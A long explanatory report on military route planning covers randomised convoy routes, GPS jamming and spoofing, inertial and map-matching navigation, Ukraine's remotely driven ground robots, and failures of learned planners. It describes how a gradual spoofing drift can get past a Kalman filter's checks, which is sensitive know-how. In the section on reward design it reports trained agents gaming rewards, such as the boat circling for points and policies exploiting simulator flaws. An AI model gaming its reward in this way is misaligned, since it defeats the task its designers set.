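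*Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) studied models trained to choose the right path instead of predicting each cost accurately. Such training usually gives better routes, but an opponent who knew the model could make its routes worse than those from a model trained to predict costs accurately. Training on networks that already contained attacks restored the advantage.

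### Enemies who watch and adapt

In the game of Černý and colleagues, the enemy chooses all the attacks before the convoy sets off. This describes mines and prepared ambushes better than drones. If a drone crew sees the truck turn onto the second road and can still reach it in time, choosing the road at random has not protected the truck. *Path-Planning Strategies for Ambush Avoidance* (Joseph, 2005) also analyses games in which the enemy picks ambush sites using live updates on the traveller's position, which is closer to what Ukrainian drivers face.

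The convoy can also adapt, for example by sending a drone ahead and turning back if the drone finds an ambush. McMahan and colleagues called the inability to plan for such observations the most important gap in their method, but leaving them out made the problem quick to solve.

*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a traveller who adapts on the way does at least as well on average as one who fixes the path at the start. The researchers also simulated a convoy crossing a grid of 36 intersections in a city held by insurgents. The convoy commander does not know whether the insurgent leader will reinforce the most valuable intersection nearby, or expect her to foresee that and reinforce the second most valuable. She updates her beliefs after each move. The average reward fell from about 70 without an opponent to between 30 and 40 with one. Planning for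 an opponent raised the average reward by nearly 5 points when he was present and lowered it by about as much when he was absent.

Unlike an equilibrium strategy, their approach can exploit an enemy's habits. If the enemy in the two-road game always covers the first road, the truck can take the second at a cost of 2. But if he notices and switches, the cost rises to 6. The coin toss has a cost of 3.5 in either case, so it is the better choice when the staff know little about the enemy or suspect that he is studying them.

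Černý and colleagues report no trials with real vehicles or with people playing the enemy. Their evidence supports the claim that fixed routes are highly exploitable in their model, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of real convoys would survive.

### Can a commander justify a fatal draw?

Suppose the coin toss sends a truck down the slower road and an ambush kills the driver. The faster road was clear that day. The driver's family asks why he wasn't on it, and the only direct answer is that the route was chosen at random.

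Always taking the first road would have been easier to explain and justify than the coin toss. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) describes US doctrine as requiring a commander to select the course of action with the greatest promise of success, given what the enemy is able to do. In the two-road game, this naturally leads to the first road, because its worst case is 5 and the second road's is 6. But once the enemy learns that the commander always takes the first road, every trip will bring greater losses than the coin toss would, and those losses may include drivers.

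The commander should therefore justify the policy of drawing lots, with these roads and these odds, rather than the road that was drawn. If the enemy plays his best strategy, every road in the draw has the same expected losses, so the second road was no worse a choice than the first when the truck left. A clearly worse road would have had a probability of zero. The first road turned out to be clear, but that doesn't show the commander should have used it, because it would not have stayed clear if he always used it.

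I find no reason in the mathematics to treat this as an excuse for every draw.

The defence is only as good as the estimates used to set the odds. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, observed that the hard part is reducing a complex military situation to a table of payoffs, and proposed a ten-step method for doing so. If the staff ignored a report of an ambush drone on the second road, the random draw does not excuse them, because they should have lowered the odds of choosing that road, perhaps to zero, before the draw.

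Overruling a draw because the chosen road looks unattractive makes the truck easier to predict. Suppose the commander cancels half of the draws that select the slower road. The truck then takes the first road 75% of the time, and an enemy who notices can raise the average penalty from 3.5 to 4.25 by covering that road. New information is a good reason to recalculate and draw again, but dislike of the slow road is not, since the odds already account for its length.

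Some commanders may care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about the average outcome. They have reason to change what the software minimises, but not necessarily to stop randomising. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) found that an interdictor who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can still benefit significantly from randomising.

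Drawing lots also differs morally from planning to lose a particular vehicle. *Optimal Path Planning in Hostile Environments* (Kaczmarczyk, Schierreich and colleagues, 2026) studies hazards that destroy one vehicle and then need time to reload. Its planner may send one vehicle into such a hazard so that the next can pass safely. That could be a good way to use a cargo robot, but if the vehicle had a crew, the commander would be choosing who dies. A draw still exposes crews to danger, but nobody picks which crew will face it, and if the staff assign crews before drawing the routes, each crew starts with the same odds.

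After a death, investigators need to be able to check that the route was drawn at random, which is a separate question from whether anyone is legally responsible. The staff should keep the inputs, probabilities, time and result of every draw, including those they discarded. Otherwise investigators can't tell a random route from one that an officer picked by redrawing until he liked the result. These records must be as secret as the route, because an enemy who obtains them can calculate the odds for the next convoy.

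## Staying on the route when satellite positioning fails

Following the route the staff have chosen requires knowing where the soldier or vehicle is. A soldier on foot usually reads this from a phone or tablet and can check it against the hills and buildings in view. A crewed vehicle has a similar display, sometimes supported by motion sensors, and its driver can look out of the window. An unmanned ground vehicle has a satellite receiver, cameras and perhaps a laser scanner, and its operator may be many kilometres away, watching a video feed.

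All three rely first on satellite navigation, such as the American GPS. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its position, and the receiver calculates its distance from the satellite using the time the signal took to arrive. The receiver needs four satellites because it has four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error in its clock. An error of a millionth of a second in the measured travel time changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

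### What jamming and spoofing do

The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up and their signals are very faint on arrival, so even a small transmitter nearby can drown them out, which is called jamming. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, so the receiver calculates a false position.

A jammed receiver normally shows a warning or a frozen position, and automatic rerouting stops because it has no starting point. But some navigation software keeps moving the vehicle's icon along the planned route at the last known speed, which is helpful in a tunnel. If a truck loses the signal at 40 kilometres an hour and then halts behind a broken-down vehicle, the icon will be two kilometres ahead of it three minutes later.

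Spoofing can be much harder to notice. The truck carrying shells to the battery by way of the crossroads and the bridge might be five minutes short of the bridge when a spoofer makes its receiver place it on the other road, ten minutes past the village. That road also leads to the battery, so the rerouting software directs the driver to carry on. The remaining time rises from 35 minutes to 40, which the driver could easily put down to traffic. The first clear sign of trouble is a river that isn't on the screen. If the road forks at the bridge, the driver gets no instruction about which way to go.

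A robot following a stored path has no driver to notice when a landmark, such as a river, doesn't match the map. If false signals place it 20 metres to the left of its path, it will steer 20 metres to the right, and the operator's map will show it on the route. This error hardly affects the arrival time, but it can take the robot out of a lane that engineers have cleared of mines.

A simple way for a convoy to check for spoofing is to compare its trucks' calculated positions. A basic spoofer broadcasts a single set of signals, so every receiver in range tends to calculate the same position. If three trucks 100 metres apart appear to be in the same place, the positions are probably false. The trucks have to share their positions by radio to make this comparison, and the enemy may be jamming the radios too.

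### Counting from the last known position

An inertial sensor needs no outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer adds these up from the last known position. This is a form of dead reckoning. Nobody can jam it from a distance, but its errors grow quickly, because the computer adds up acceleration to get speed and then adds up speed to get position. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error after time *t* of:

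error = ½ a t²

One thousandth of gravity is 0.0098 metres per second squared. Over ten minutes, or 600 seconds, a constant acceleration error of that size produces a position error of ½ × 0.0098 × 600², or about 1.8 kilometres.

| Time without correction | Error in speed | Error in position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 km/h | 18 m |
| 5 minutes | 11 km/h | 440 m |
| 10 minutes | 21 km/h | 1.8 km |

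The same error can occur with a working sensor. If its estimate of level is off by 0.06 degrees, the computer counts a thousandth of gravity as forward acceleration. The position error shrinks in proportion to the instrument's error, so an instrument with a twentieth of the error would be about 90 metres off after ten minutes.

Stopping reduces the error because a parked vehicle's true speed is zero, so the computer can reset its speed estimate to match. A driver who stops briefly every minute would limit the error to 18 metres per minute, or 180 metres after ten minutes. Good software also uses the false speed to estimate the sensor's error and remove it, so later minutes add even less. However, stopping every minute is dangerous for a truck on a road under drone attack.

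The computer can also estimate distance by wheel odometry, multiplying the turns of the wheel by its circumference. The error grows with distance, whereas accelerometer error grows with the square of time. At 15 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers 2.5 kilometres in ten minutes. If the count is 5% too high, the estimated position is off by 125 metres, far less than with an uncorrected accelerometer.

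Counting wheel turns overstates the distance driven when the wheels slip. On mud or snow, a wheel may turn fast enough for 10 kilometres an hour while the vehicle moves at 8, so the count records 10 kilometres for every 8 driven. Letting air out of the tyres can help a truck cross a soft field, but it also shortens the distance covered with each turn. A heading error of one degree puts the vehicle 17 metres to the side for every kilometre it drives.

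### Getting a new fix

Dead reckoning can only slow the growth of position error. Removing the error requires measuring the vehicle's position relative to something whose location is known.

A vehicle that loses satellite positioning can match what its sensors detect to a stored map. Software can compare the view from a camera on the vehicle, or on a drone above it, with satellite images. Radar can be used similarly in darkness, smoke or fog, although an enemy may detect its transmissions. A record of heights can also be enough. If a vehicle has climbed 3 metres, dropped 5 and climbed 2 over successive 100-metre stretches, software can look for that pattern near its estimated position. The squared differences add up to 1 for a road with changes of +3, −4 and +2, and to 40 for a road with changes of +1, +1 and +2, so the first road is a much closer match.

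Map matching works badly on a flat plain, where every road produces the same result. Snow, new craters and demolished buildings can make a correct map look wrong. A village with repeating streets can produce a high-confidence match to the wrong street. Deliberately manipulated images can also make matching fail.

GPS has an encrypted military signal, M-code, which an enemy without the keys cannot readily counterfeit. Military receivers can also use antennas that are less sensitive in the direction of a jammer. In open terrain the jammer's power falls with the square of distance, so equipment that tolerates 100 times as much interference reduces the jammed radius by a factor of ten. A jammer that would stop ordinary receivers within 30 kilometres would then work only within 3. The smaller radius greatly helps a supply depot, but it may not help a robot whose last stop is within 3 kilometres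 of the jammer.

A soldier can find their position with a map and compass, without any electronics. The soldier takes bearings to two landmarks that are also on the map, draws a line back from each, and reads the position where the lines cross. A two-degree error in a bearing to a hill three kilometres away moves that line by about 105 metres. This is much less accurate than satellite positioning, but the error does not grow with time. The method requires visible landmarks and somebody trained to use them. Because steel disturbs a compass, the soldier may also have to walk away from the vehicle to take the bearings.

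### Combining sources and rejecting bad ones

A navigation computer usually combines these sources with a Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. The filter predicts the vehicle's position from its recent motion, then corrects the prediction whenever a measurement arrives. It weights each source by 1/σ², where σ is the source's typical error.

For example, dead reckoning might put a truck 4,000 metres along a road, with a typical error of 100 metres, while a camera match puts it at 4,090 metres, with a typical error of 50. The camera match gets four times the weight, so the combined estimate is 4,072 metres, with a typical error of about 45. The combined estimate is more accurate than either source alone, provided that their errors are independent.

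Now a satellite fix puts the truck at 4,600 metres, with a stated accuracy of 5 metres. If the filter accepted that accuracy, it would move the estimate to 4,593 metres and give the other sources almost no weight. To prevent this, the software first checks whether the new measurement is plausible. The fix is 528 metres from the estimate, nearly 12 times the expected difference of about 45 metres. A common rule is to reject any measurement that differs from the estimate by more than three times the expected amount.

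A spoofer can get around this check by shifting the position gradually. If the false position starts at the true one and moves ahead of it by one metre per second, each fix is close to the last and the filter accepts them all. After ten minutes the estimate is 600 metres off. Comparing the satellite track with wheel odometry over a longer period can reveal the error. At 15 kilometres an hour, the odometer records 2,500 metres in those ten minutes, while the satellite track shows 3,100. A 5% odometry error would explain only 125 metres of the difference.

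Even this check can fail if the filter uses satellite fixes to calibrate the wheels, as many do to allow for tyre wear. The filter may then raise its estimate of wheel size by 24% and accept the false track. Tyres don't grow that much during a supply run, so engineers can prevent this error by limiting how far the calibration can change.

The software can also make the opposite mistake and reject genuine satellite fixes. A truck might leave a jammed area with its inertial position off by 1.8 kilometres while the filter still estimates its typical error at 100 metres. The first genuine fix is then so far from the estimated position that the software rejects it, along with every later one. To prevent this, the filter must keep increasing its error estimate for as long as it has nothing to check its position against. The display should show that estimate as a growing circle around the vehicle,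 so that when the circle covers two possible roads, the dispatcher knows to ask what the driver can see.

### How a vehicle drives itself off the road

Off-road autonomous vehicles build a second, local map as they drive, because knowing the position to within five metres isn't enough to avoid a ditch two metres away. Lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses, gives the shape of the ground. Cameras help distinguish grass from rock, usually with a learned model. The software divides the area ahead into small cells, rates how hard each is to cross, and searches for a short path in the general direction of the planned route. It repeats this several times a second as new data comes in.

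The division of labour is the same as in the simulated robot of the 1990s, in which a reflex layer dealt with shell craters and an upper layer with the whole journey. The biggest change is in how well the vehicle can sense what is ahead, and this also limits its speed. A vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop from 30 kilometres an hour and 39 metres from 50.

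Ditches are particularly hard for a laser scanner to detect. If the scanner is two metres above the ground and a one-metre-wide ditch is 20 metres away, a beam that just clears the near edge hits the far wall 10 centimetres below the top, so only that 10-centimetre strip is visible. From 40 metres away, the strip is 5 centimetres high. The scanner may also record tall grass as a solid wall and send the vehicle on a long detour around something it could have driven through.

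Soft ground can look safe until the wheels are in it, so the vehicle also has to monitor its own motion. *Incipient Immobilization Detection for Lightweight Rovers Operating in Deformable Terrain*, by Lines, Elliott and Ray, describes a method for four-wheeled rovers that carry scientific instruments over polar snow. The method runs several simple models, some of a rover driving normally and others of one getting stuck, and finds which best explains the latest sensor readings. On field data, it warned an average of 1.8 metres and 2.9 seconds before the rover stopped completely.

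That could be enough for a slow rover to change how it drives or drop a towed load. But a supply robot at 15 kilometres an hour covers 1.8 metres in less than half a second, and the snow tests don't show how much warning it would get. An earlier approach that Lines and colleagues discuss needed at least 30 measurements to estimate the soil's properties. At ten measurements a second, that takes three seconds, during which a rover moving at one to two metres a second would travel three to six metres and might already be stuck.

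### From RACER to the front

The best-known trials of fast off-road driving came from RACER, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In the first experiment, at Fort Irwin in California in 2022, three teams completed more than 40 autonomous runs of about three kilometres each, at speeds just under 32 kilometres an hour. By late 2023, vehicles with nobody aboard were crossing unfamiliar ground in Texas. They made more than 30 runs on courses of 5 to 16 kilometres, covered over 240 kilometres in total, and reached 48 kilometres an hour.

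These are good results for open country, and the improvement in a year and a half was large, though nobody was attacking the vehicles. Distance and top speed also don't show how often a person had to step in, which matters more to a supply unit. If a vehicle needs help once every 10 kilometres on average, at random points, only about 14% of 20-kilometre runs will finish without help.

Evidence from newer products is harder to compare. In October 2026 the American companies Forterra and Hypercraft showed the Razorback vehicle, which uses Forterra's AutoDrive software. Ceder (2026), in *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions*, reports that AutoDrive is on more than 200 vehicles in active service. A company spokesperson said Forterra had completed 88 missions to evacuate casualties from the Ukrainian front.

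Eighty-eight evacuations under fire are in some ways more impressive than 240 kilometres in Texas. But the figure doesn't include speeds, distances or interventions, so the software may have driven the whole way, or an operator may have done most of the driving. Ukraine's other ground robots also carry out far more missions.

### How operators drive Ukraine's ground robots

Where the route becomes too dangerous for trucks, Ukraine's ground robots carry ammunition, water, food and batteries the rest of the way to scattered positions. They may bring wounded soldiers back on the return trip. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation. The brigade's monthly robot deliveries grew from 30 tonnes in January 2025 to 300 tonnes a year later.

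Operators steer nearly all of these robots remotely, watching video from the robot, often for hours. Most systems sold as autonomous follow a preset path or avoid simple obstacles, and the operator still makes the important decisions. Bidochko cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. The estimate is one executive's guess and covers more than ground vehicles, but it fits with everything else known about how units use the robots.

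In Gatopoulos and Arhirova's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, Danylo Tsvok, who leads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says the aim is to be efficient on the battlefield rather than to reach 100% autonomy.

Remote driving makes the robot less dependent on satellite positioning, because an operator who recognises the road can steer without it. In exchange, the robot depends on its control link. Many early models had a control range of two to five kilometres, while routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through ground that Russian drones watch. Crews switch between four kinds of link:

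- Ordinary radio is simple, but hills block it and the enemy can jam it.
- A drone overhead can relay the radio signal past a hill, as long as it stays in the air.
- Fibre-optic cable resists jamming, but it can snag or break and its length limits the route.
- Starlink satellite terminals work far from the operator, although the uplink is often too slow for continuous video from combat robots.

Since mid-2026 Russia has also fielded equipment that jams the frequencies Starlink terminals use. Its main targets are drones flying far behind the front, but ground robots using Starlink lose their link too.

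Longer missions make these failures much more likely. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a Bizon robot travelled about 12 kilometres to reach a casualty and 12 back, on a route that commanders thought too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The round trip took 12 hours, compared with just over an hour and a half at the robots' typical top speed of 15 kilometres an hour. A drone hit the robot on the way and the link briefly went down, but the wounded soldier survived.

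If a link fails at random once every four hours on average, a robot has a 67% chance of completing a 96-minute trip without losing the link. For a 12-hour trip, the chance is 5%. A planner that calculates travel time from top speed will therefore badly underestimate how often the operator loses contact. It should also account for link coverage on each stretch of the route. A valley floor with firm soil and no known enemy is a poor choice if the video cuts out halfway along it.

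A robot on a long mission will almost certainly lose its link to its operator at some point. It can then stop and wait, which leaves it on an exposed road, or it can continue along its stored path or go back the way it came. The last two options require it to know where it is, but a jammer may have cut off satellite positioning along with the link. With odometry that is 2% out, a robot that turns back towards an operator three kilometres away could miss by 60 metres, several times the width of a road. It would need to recognise its surroundings, or its own wheel tracks, to get home. Bidochko reports that developers are now working on navigation without GPS, automatic switching between links and the ability to continue or return after losing contact.

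### How many missions, and how many losses

The Ukrainian defence ministry publishes monthly counts of supply and evacuation missions by ground robots, which Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) reproduces:

| Month in 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
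| June | 16,663 |
| July | 19,935 |
| August | 25,136 |
| September | 28,491 |
| October | 31,398 |

The total for the ten months is 171,253, and the October figure equals one mission every 85 seconds. Units log the missions in Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, and staff of the defence technology programme Brave1 verify them. Verified missions earn units points they can exchange for equipment, so they have a reason to log everything they can. The checks make it unlikely that units invent missions on a large scale, but it would be harder to catch a unit splitting one long delivery into two short ones.

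The count appears to cover completed missions, so it can't show how often robots fail. Ukraine doesn't seem to have published its total robot losses or how many it lost to broken links, terrain or attack. The available evidence is a handful of cases and one brigade's experience. Maksym Vasylchenko, who runs the robot maker Tencore, said in late 2025 that a brigade working with the company was losing two to five robots a day.

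In January 2026, the ministry recorded about two missions a day for each of the 117 units using ground robots. A brigade losing two to five robots a day must have been far busier than average, or have had many failures that never entered the ministry's count, or both.

Individual rescues also show that a single success can take several robots. Six robots went to fetch a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and all six were destroyed. The seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. In August, Murdoch (2026), in *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, described Russian drones and artillery attacking robots that were carrying the wounded. Losing six robots to save one life is justified when the alternative is to send rescue teams over the same ground. But cases like these reach the press because they are dramatic, and most of the 31,398 missions in October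 were presumably far more routine. *Ukraine’s New Battlefield Robot Drove, Swam and Hauled Ammo for 40 Km*, from UNITED24 Media, describes the first frontline mission of an amphibious robot, but a successful debut also attracts coverage because it is dramatic, so it is weak evidence of how typical missions go.

Better data on causes would still be hard to interpret, because the causes overlap. A robot might lose its video link, roll into a crater, and sit there for an hour until a drone destroys it. One unit might record this as a loss to attack and another as a loss to jamming. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a better link might have saved that robot but armour would not.

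Ukraine publishes more about Russian losses, but the totals depend heavily on what counts as a loss. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) covers the year up to mid-September and reports more than 500 ground robots destroyed or knocked out in August alone. Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026) puts the figure for the year above 4,000 by late November. Yet a separate official tally by the Ukrainian General Staff stood at 3,213, more than 780 lower, even though it goes back to 2022. The higher count may include robots that were hit and later repaired, or hit twice.

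### Practising with map and compass

Armies expect these failures and have begun to train for them again. In December 2026, *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026) reported that the Army was again emphasizing some of its most basic skills, because soldiers may not have GPS or radio on future battlefields. A senior leader of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment called for this emphasis.

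The renewed emphasis on compass training is good evidence that the Army fears its electronic navigation could fail, since an army confident in its backup electronics would have less reason to train with compasses. It is weaker evidence that soldiers can navigate without those electronics. It suggests that their skills had slipped, and it doesn't show how many drivers could now find a bridge at night with a blank screen.

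People who follow a screen may also stop paying attention to the ground. This matters most for spoofing, where the best defence is often a driver who notices a river that the display doesn't show at their position. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a yearlong study that will use virtual reality to compare what people observe and remember with and without navigation aids. The study was just starting in June 2026, so results are unlikely before the middle of 2027.

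Compass training also doesn't help with an uncrewed robot, because an operator 15 kilometres away can take a bearing only from landmarks in a video feed that may soon fail. Operators could practise by studying the route's landmarks beforehand and driving part of each exercise with the satellite position switched off. Drivers of crewed trucks could do the same, marking their position on a paper map at each halt before they look at the screen. A commander could use the gap between the two positions to judge how far the unit could get without GPS.

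## How learned planners fail in new conditions and under deception

A learned planner usually still returns a route when it meets unfamiliar conditions. That route may be bad because of how the planner was trained, but it looks like any other, so the driver gets no clear sign of failure such as a blank screen.

### Learning a route by trial and error

Many learned planners are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and receives a score. The *state* is the information available when the software chooses an action, such as the vehicle's position and the nearest known threats. The *action* is what it chooses, and the *reward* is the score it receives afterwards. Training adjusts the *policy*, the rule that turns each state into an action, to increase the total reward.

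Suppose the truck carrying shells loses one point for every minute it drives. From the crossroads, the road to the bridge takes 10 minutes and the bridge is 30 minutes from the battery, so turning towards the bridge is really worth −40. The software doesn't know this and starts with a guess of −60. After each trial it moves the guess towards what it has just seen:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + value of next state − old estimate)

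If the learning rate is 0.5 and the software already values the bridge correctly at −30, the first trial gives −60 + 0.5 × (−10 − 30 + 60), or −50. The second gives −45 and the third −42.5. The policy is then to take the road with the highest estimate, but during training the software sometimes chooses at random so that it also tries roads it first rated badly.

A table can hold estimates for five places but not for every combination of position, speed and threat, so in practice a neural network produces the estimates. The network also gives estimates for states that never came up in training, which makes the method useful but causes many of its failures.

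In the master's thesis *Advanced Path Planning for Jet Fighter Aircrafts Utilizing Dynamic Threat Level Discrimination*, Yücel (2026) gave a simulated fighter pilot eight numbers describing the direction of the goal and the danger nearby. The pilot could choose from five heading changes, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. It earned 700 points for reaching the goal and lost 350 for a collision, with smaller rewards for progress and penalties for exposure to threats. Training took 4,000 simulated flights by default.

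If we count only the two large numbers, a pilot that crashes on two flights out of three averages a score of zero. No air force would accept that crash rate, and Yücel presumably chose the numbers to make training work. But they are the software's only information about how bad a crash is.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

In 2016 OpenAI described a boat-racing game in which its trained agent never finished the course. The game gave points for hitting targets along the way, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

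Policies can exploit flaws in a simulator in the same way. For example, a simulator might check only every ten seconds whether an enemy observer can see the truck. At 54 kilometres an hour, the truck covers 150 metres between checks, so a policy that times its approach can cross a 100-metre gap in the trees unseen every time in the simulator. A real observer watching the gap continuously could see the truck cross.

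A reward that looks sensible can still lead a planner to take too many risks. In *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (2026), Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues trained a policy to cross a field 100 units long, full of hazards that sweep round like garden sprinklers. The policy earned 25 points for reaching the far side and 0.005 for progress, and lost 2 for being hit. When they cut the reward for reaching the far side to 5 and raised the reward for progress to 0.1, the average path fell from 135 steps to 127, but the success rate dropped from 85% to 75%.

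The difference in rewards may explain this. If the progress reward applies to each unit of distance, an agent hit halfway across scored −1.75 under the first scheme and +3 under the second, before smaller penalties and the discount on later rewards. A supply planner trained to value progress over arrival could similarly learn to prefer a delivery that fails halfway to one that arrives slowly.

### RAND's simulated air missions

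Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) at RAND, an American research organisation, met these problems early. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, they trained agents on highly simplified missions against air defences. The agents learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft exploiting the effects of jammers and decoys on a missile site. But the researchers warned that changing the reward could alter behaviour drastically and unexpectedly. Training could also collapse, and they thought PPO, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at each update, could help somewhat.

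They also had little real-world data to check against. Few real missions have been flown against air defences, and virtually all succeeded, so the record contains almost no examples of what a planner should avoid. Supply columns probably offer more examples of failure, at least in Ukraine, but a loss report rarely includes everything the planner would have known when the trucks left.

RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, January 2024) compared reinforcement learning with conventional optimisation on the task of getting a group of aircraft through defended enemy airspace. Reinforcement learning typically did worse. This did not surprise the researchers, because optimisation is designed for well-posed problems of this kind.

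A conventional solution applies to one fixed problem, so a missile battery that appears after take-off can make it obsolete, whereas a trained policy can respond to the new situation at once. Scholl and colleagues recommended using reinforcement learning to propose an immediate response in seconds instead of minutes. Operators would review the response and could use the time gained to work out a better plan by their usual methods.

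That advice still looks sound, but it overlooks conventional planners, which can also replan. The ARGUS software for ground vehicles, for example, repairs only the affected part of a route when a new threat appears. A fresh search is useful if it finishes before the vehicle has to turn, as it usually will for a truck an hour from the danger.

### Newer comparisons, and 30 flights out of 30

Iceland and colleagues give the clearest recent picture of when learning helps. They ran 1,000 random cases in each of four settings:

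| Hazards | What the planner sees | Conventional planner | Success | Learned policy's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rotation | Everything | A* | 100% | 85.3% |
| Steady rotation | Nearby hazards | A*, replanning | 96.4% | 81.3% |
| Randomly changing speed | Everything | Sampled search, 1 second per decision | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Randomly changing speed | Nearby hazards | Sampled search, 1 second per decision | 74.8% | 75.9% |

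When the hazards were predictable, A* easily outperformed the learned policy, though it needed an average of 39 seconds of planning when it had complete information. When the hazards were random, the learned policy was compared with a conventional search that samples possible futures. Iceland and colleagues report a higher success rate for the learned policy, but the gap was about one percentage point over 1,000 cases and could easily be chance. The evidence that it was faster and took shorter paths is much stronger. It chose each action in under 3 milliseconds, and its paths averaged about 150 steps, compared with 199 for the search. With a tenth of a second per decision, the search succeeded only about half the time.

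Speed is also the main attraction of other learned planners. Le, Yang and Weintraub (2026), in *Path Planning Using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, found their learned planner significantly faster than optimal control at planning paths around circular threat zones in simulation. For surface vessels that have to sweep an area, *Critic-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Coverage Path Planning* (2026) reports routes within 0.6% of the length of an exact solver's, computed in about 32 milliseconds instead of 229 seconds. Training took about 440 GPU-hours. If a GPU-hour counts the same as an hour on the solver's machine, the time saved makes up for training after roughly 6,900 plans, which is reasonable for a fleet that replans constantly but too many for a brigade that sends two convoys a night.

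Yücel's thesis makes a more striking claim. Its abstract reports that an adaptive framework completed 30 flights out of 30 in a scenario with moving threats, where conventional planners such as RRT* fell to 16.6%. The full results make the contrast much weaker:

| Planner | Successes in 30 flights |
|---|---|
| Adaptive framework | 30 |
| A* | 30 |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 30 |
| Yücel's two search planners | 30 each |
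| Learned pilot | 27 |
| Particle swarm | 13 |
| RRT* | 5 |

RRT*, which builds a route by sampling points at random, did badly here. The older methods, A* and Dijkstra's algorithm, never failed. The adaptive framework chooses between the learned pilot and Yücel's two search planners, which extend Dijkstra's algorithm. It chose a search planner in this scenario and in the three easier ones. The perfect score therefore came from a conventional search that a learned risk estimate helped to select. The learned pilot on its own came sixth of the eight entries.

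Thirty flights are also too few to rule out luck. A planner with a true failure rate of 10% would still complete 30 independent flights about 4% of the time, so a perfect score is compatible with a rate just below that. The score also doesn't prove that the framework is more reliable than the learned pilot. If the two were equally reliable, one of them would have all three failures about a quarter of the time.

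A thousand such flights would narrow those margins but wouldn't test the learned pilot in new conditions, because all 30 used the same scenario with random changes in the wind. The pilot had also trained on the four scenarios that Yücel used to test it, with threats moved by up to 800 metres and the starting point by up to 250. Its 27 successes are therefore evidence of how it handles gusts over a familiar battlefield, but very little evidence of how it would perform over a new one.

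### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. It can cause a planner to fail even when the inputs are complete and accurate, because its training included nothing like them.

Yücel measured this on a small scale in the same thesis, training a neural network to approximate a slow risk calculation with 24,000 samples from three of the scenarios and then testing it on the fourth. The network's average error was 0.064 in the fourth scenario, compared with 0.010 to 0.020 in the three it had trained on. Its correlation with the true risk map fell only slightly, from 0.96–0.99 to 0.93.

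Correlation alone overstates how well the network coped, because the network kept most of the pattern of dangerous and safe areas but its errors in the level of danger were three to six times larger. Those errors may do little harm when a planner only compares two valleys. They matter more when the commander has set a hard limit on risk, because an underestimate can let through a route that the limit should have excluded.

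War produces changes that are harder to anticipate than a new arrangement of missile sites. If a policy is trained only against drones with a range of 10 kilometres, it does not learn to account for drone crews farther away, because they did no harm in any trial. When fibre-optic drones reach 50 kilometres, an analyst can correct a conventional planner by changing one number, but the learned planner may need retraining unless its designers made range an input and varied it widely in training.

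The usual defence is to vary the conditions in training, but this works only for conditions that designers think to vary. A second defence is to switch to another method when conditions are unfamiliar. For example, Yücel's framework allows the learned pilot only on short, low-risk missions with at most three threats, all stationary. This rule is easy to inspect, but it would be safer if it also checked whether the terrain and weapons resembled those in training.

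### Missing and degraded inputs

A planner can also fail in familiar conditions because it lacks information that it would have handled correctly. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a flight simulator that recreates this problem by giving the agent an outdated list of enemy positions, which differs from the actual missile zones. The paper also reports that it was hard to get the learned agent to fly to waypoints at all, although an ordinary autopilot did so reliably.

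*RFPPO* (2024) describes an aircraft planner that receives information about moving threats only within 10 kilometres and has a 5% chance of missing it. Training with gaps is better than assuming perfect reports, but the pattern of the gaps matters as much as their number. If the simulator applies that 5% chance independently at each step, any three consecutive reports will all go missing only about once in 8,000 times. Jamming can block every report for ten minutes, and a policy trained on brief, scattered gaps may have learned to wait for the next one.

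If software records a missing threat report as a zero, the planner can't distinguish it from a report that the road is clear. Fixed planners and learned planners both have this weakness. For both, the input should distinguish "no threat found" from "nobody has looked" and include the age of the last report. A learned planner also needs training examples with long gaps in reporting, or it won't learn to use this extra information.

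Limited visibility doesn't always hurt performance much. In the sprinkler tests with steady hazards, restricting the view to 20 units lowered the performance of both A* and the learned policy by about four percentage points. However, hazards within that distance were still shown correctly, which most real sensors could not do in rain or smoke.

### Deliberate manipulation

A learned planner's average error rate is almost no guide to its performance under deception, because an enemy, unlike bad weather, can search for its weak points. A model that misjudges one image in 10,000 will appear excellent in random testing, but an opponent who can find or create that image can make the model fail at will.

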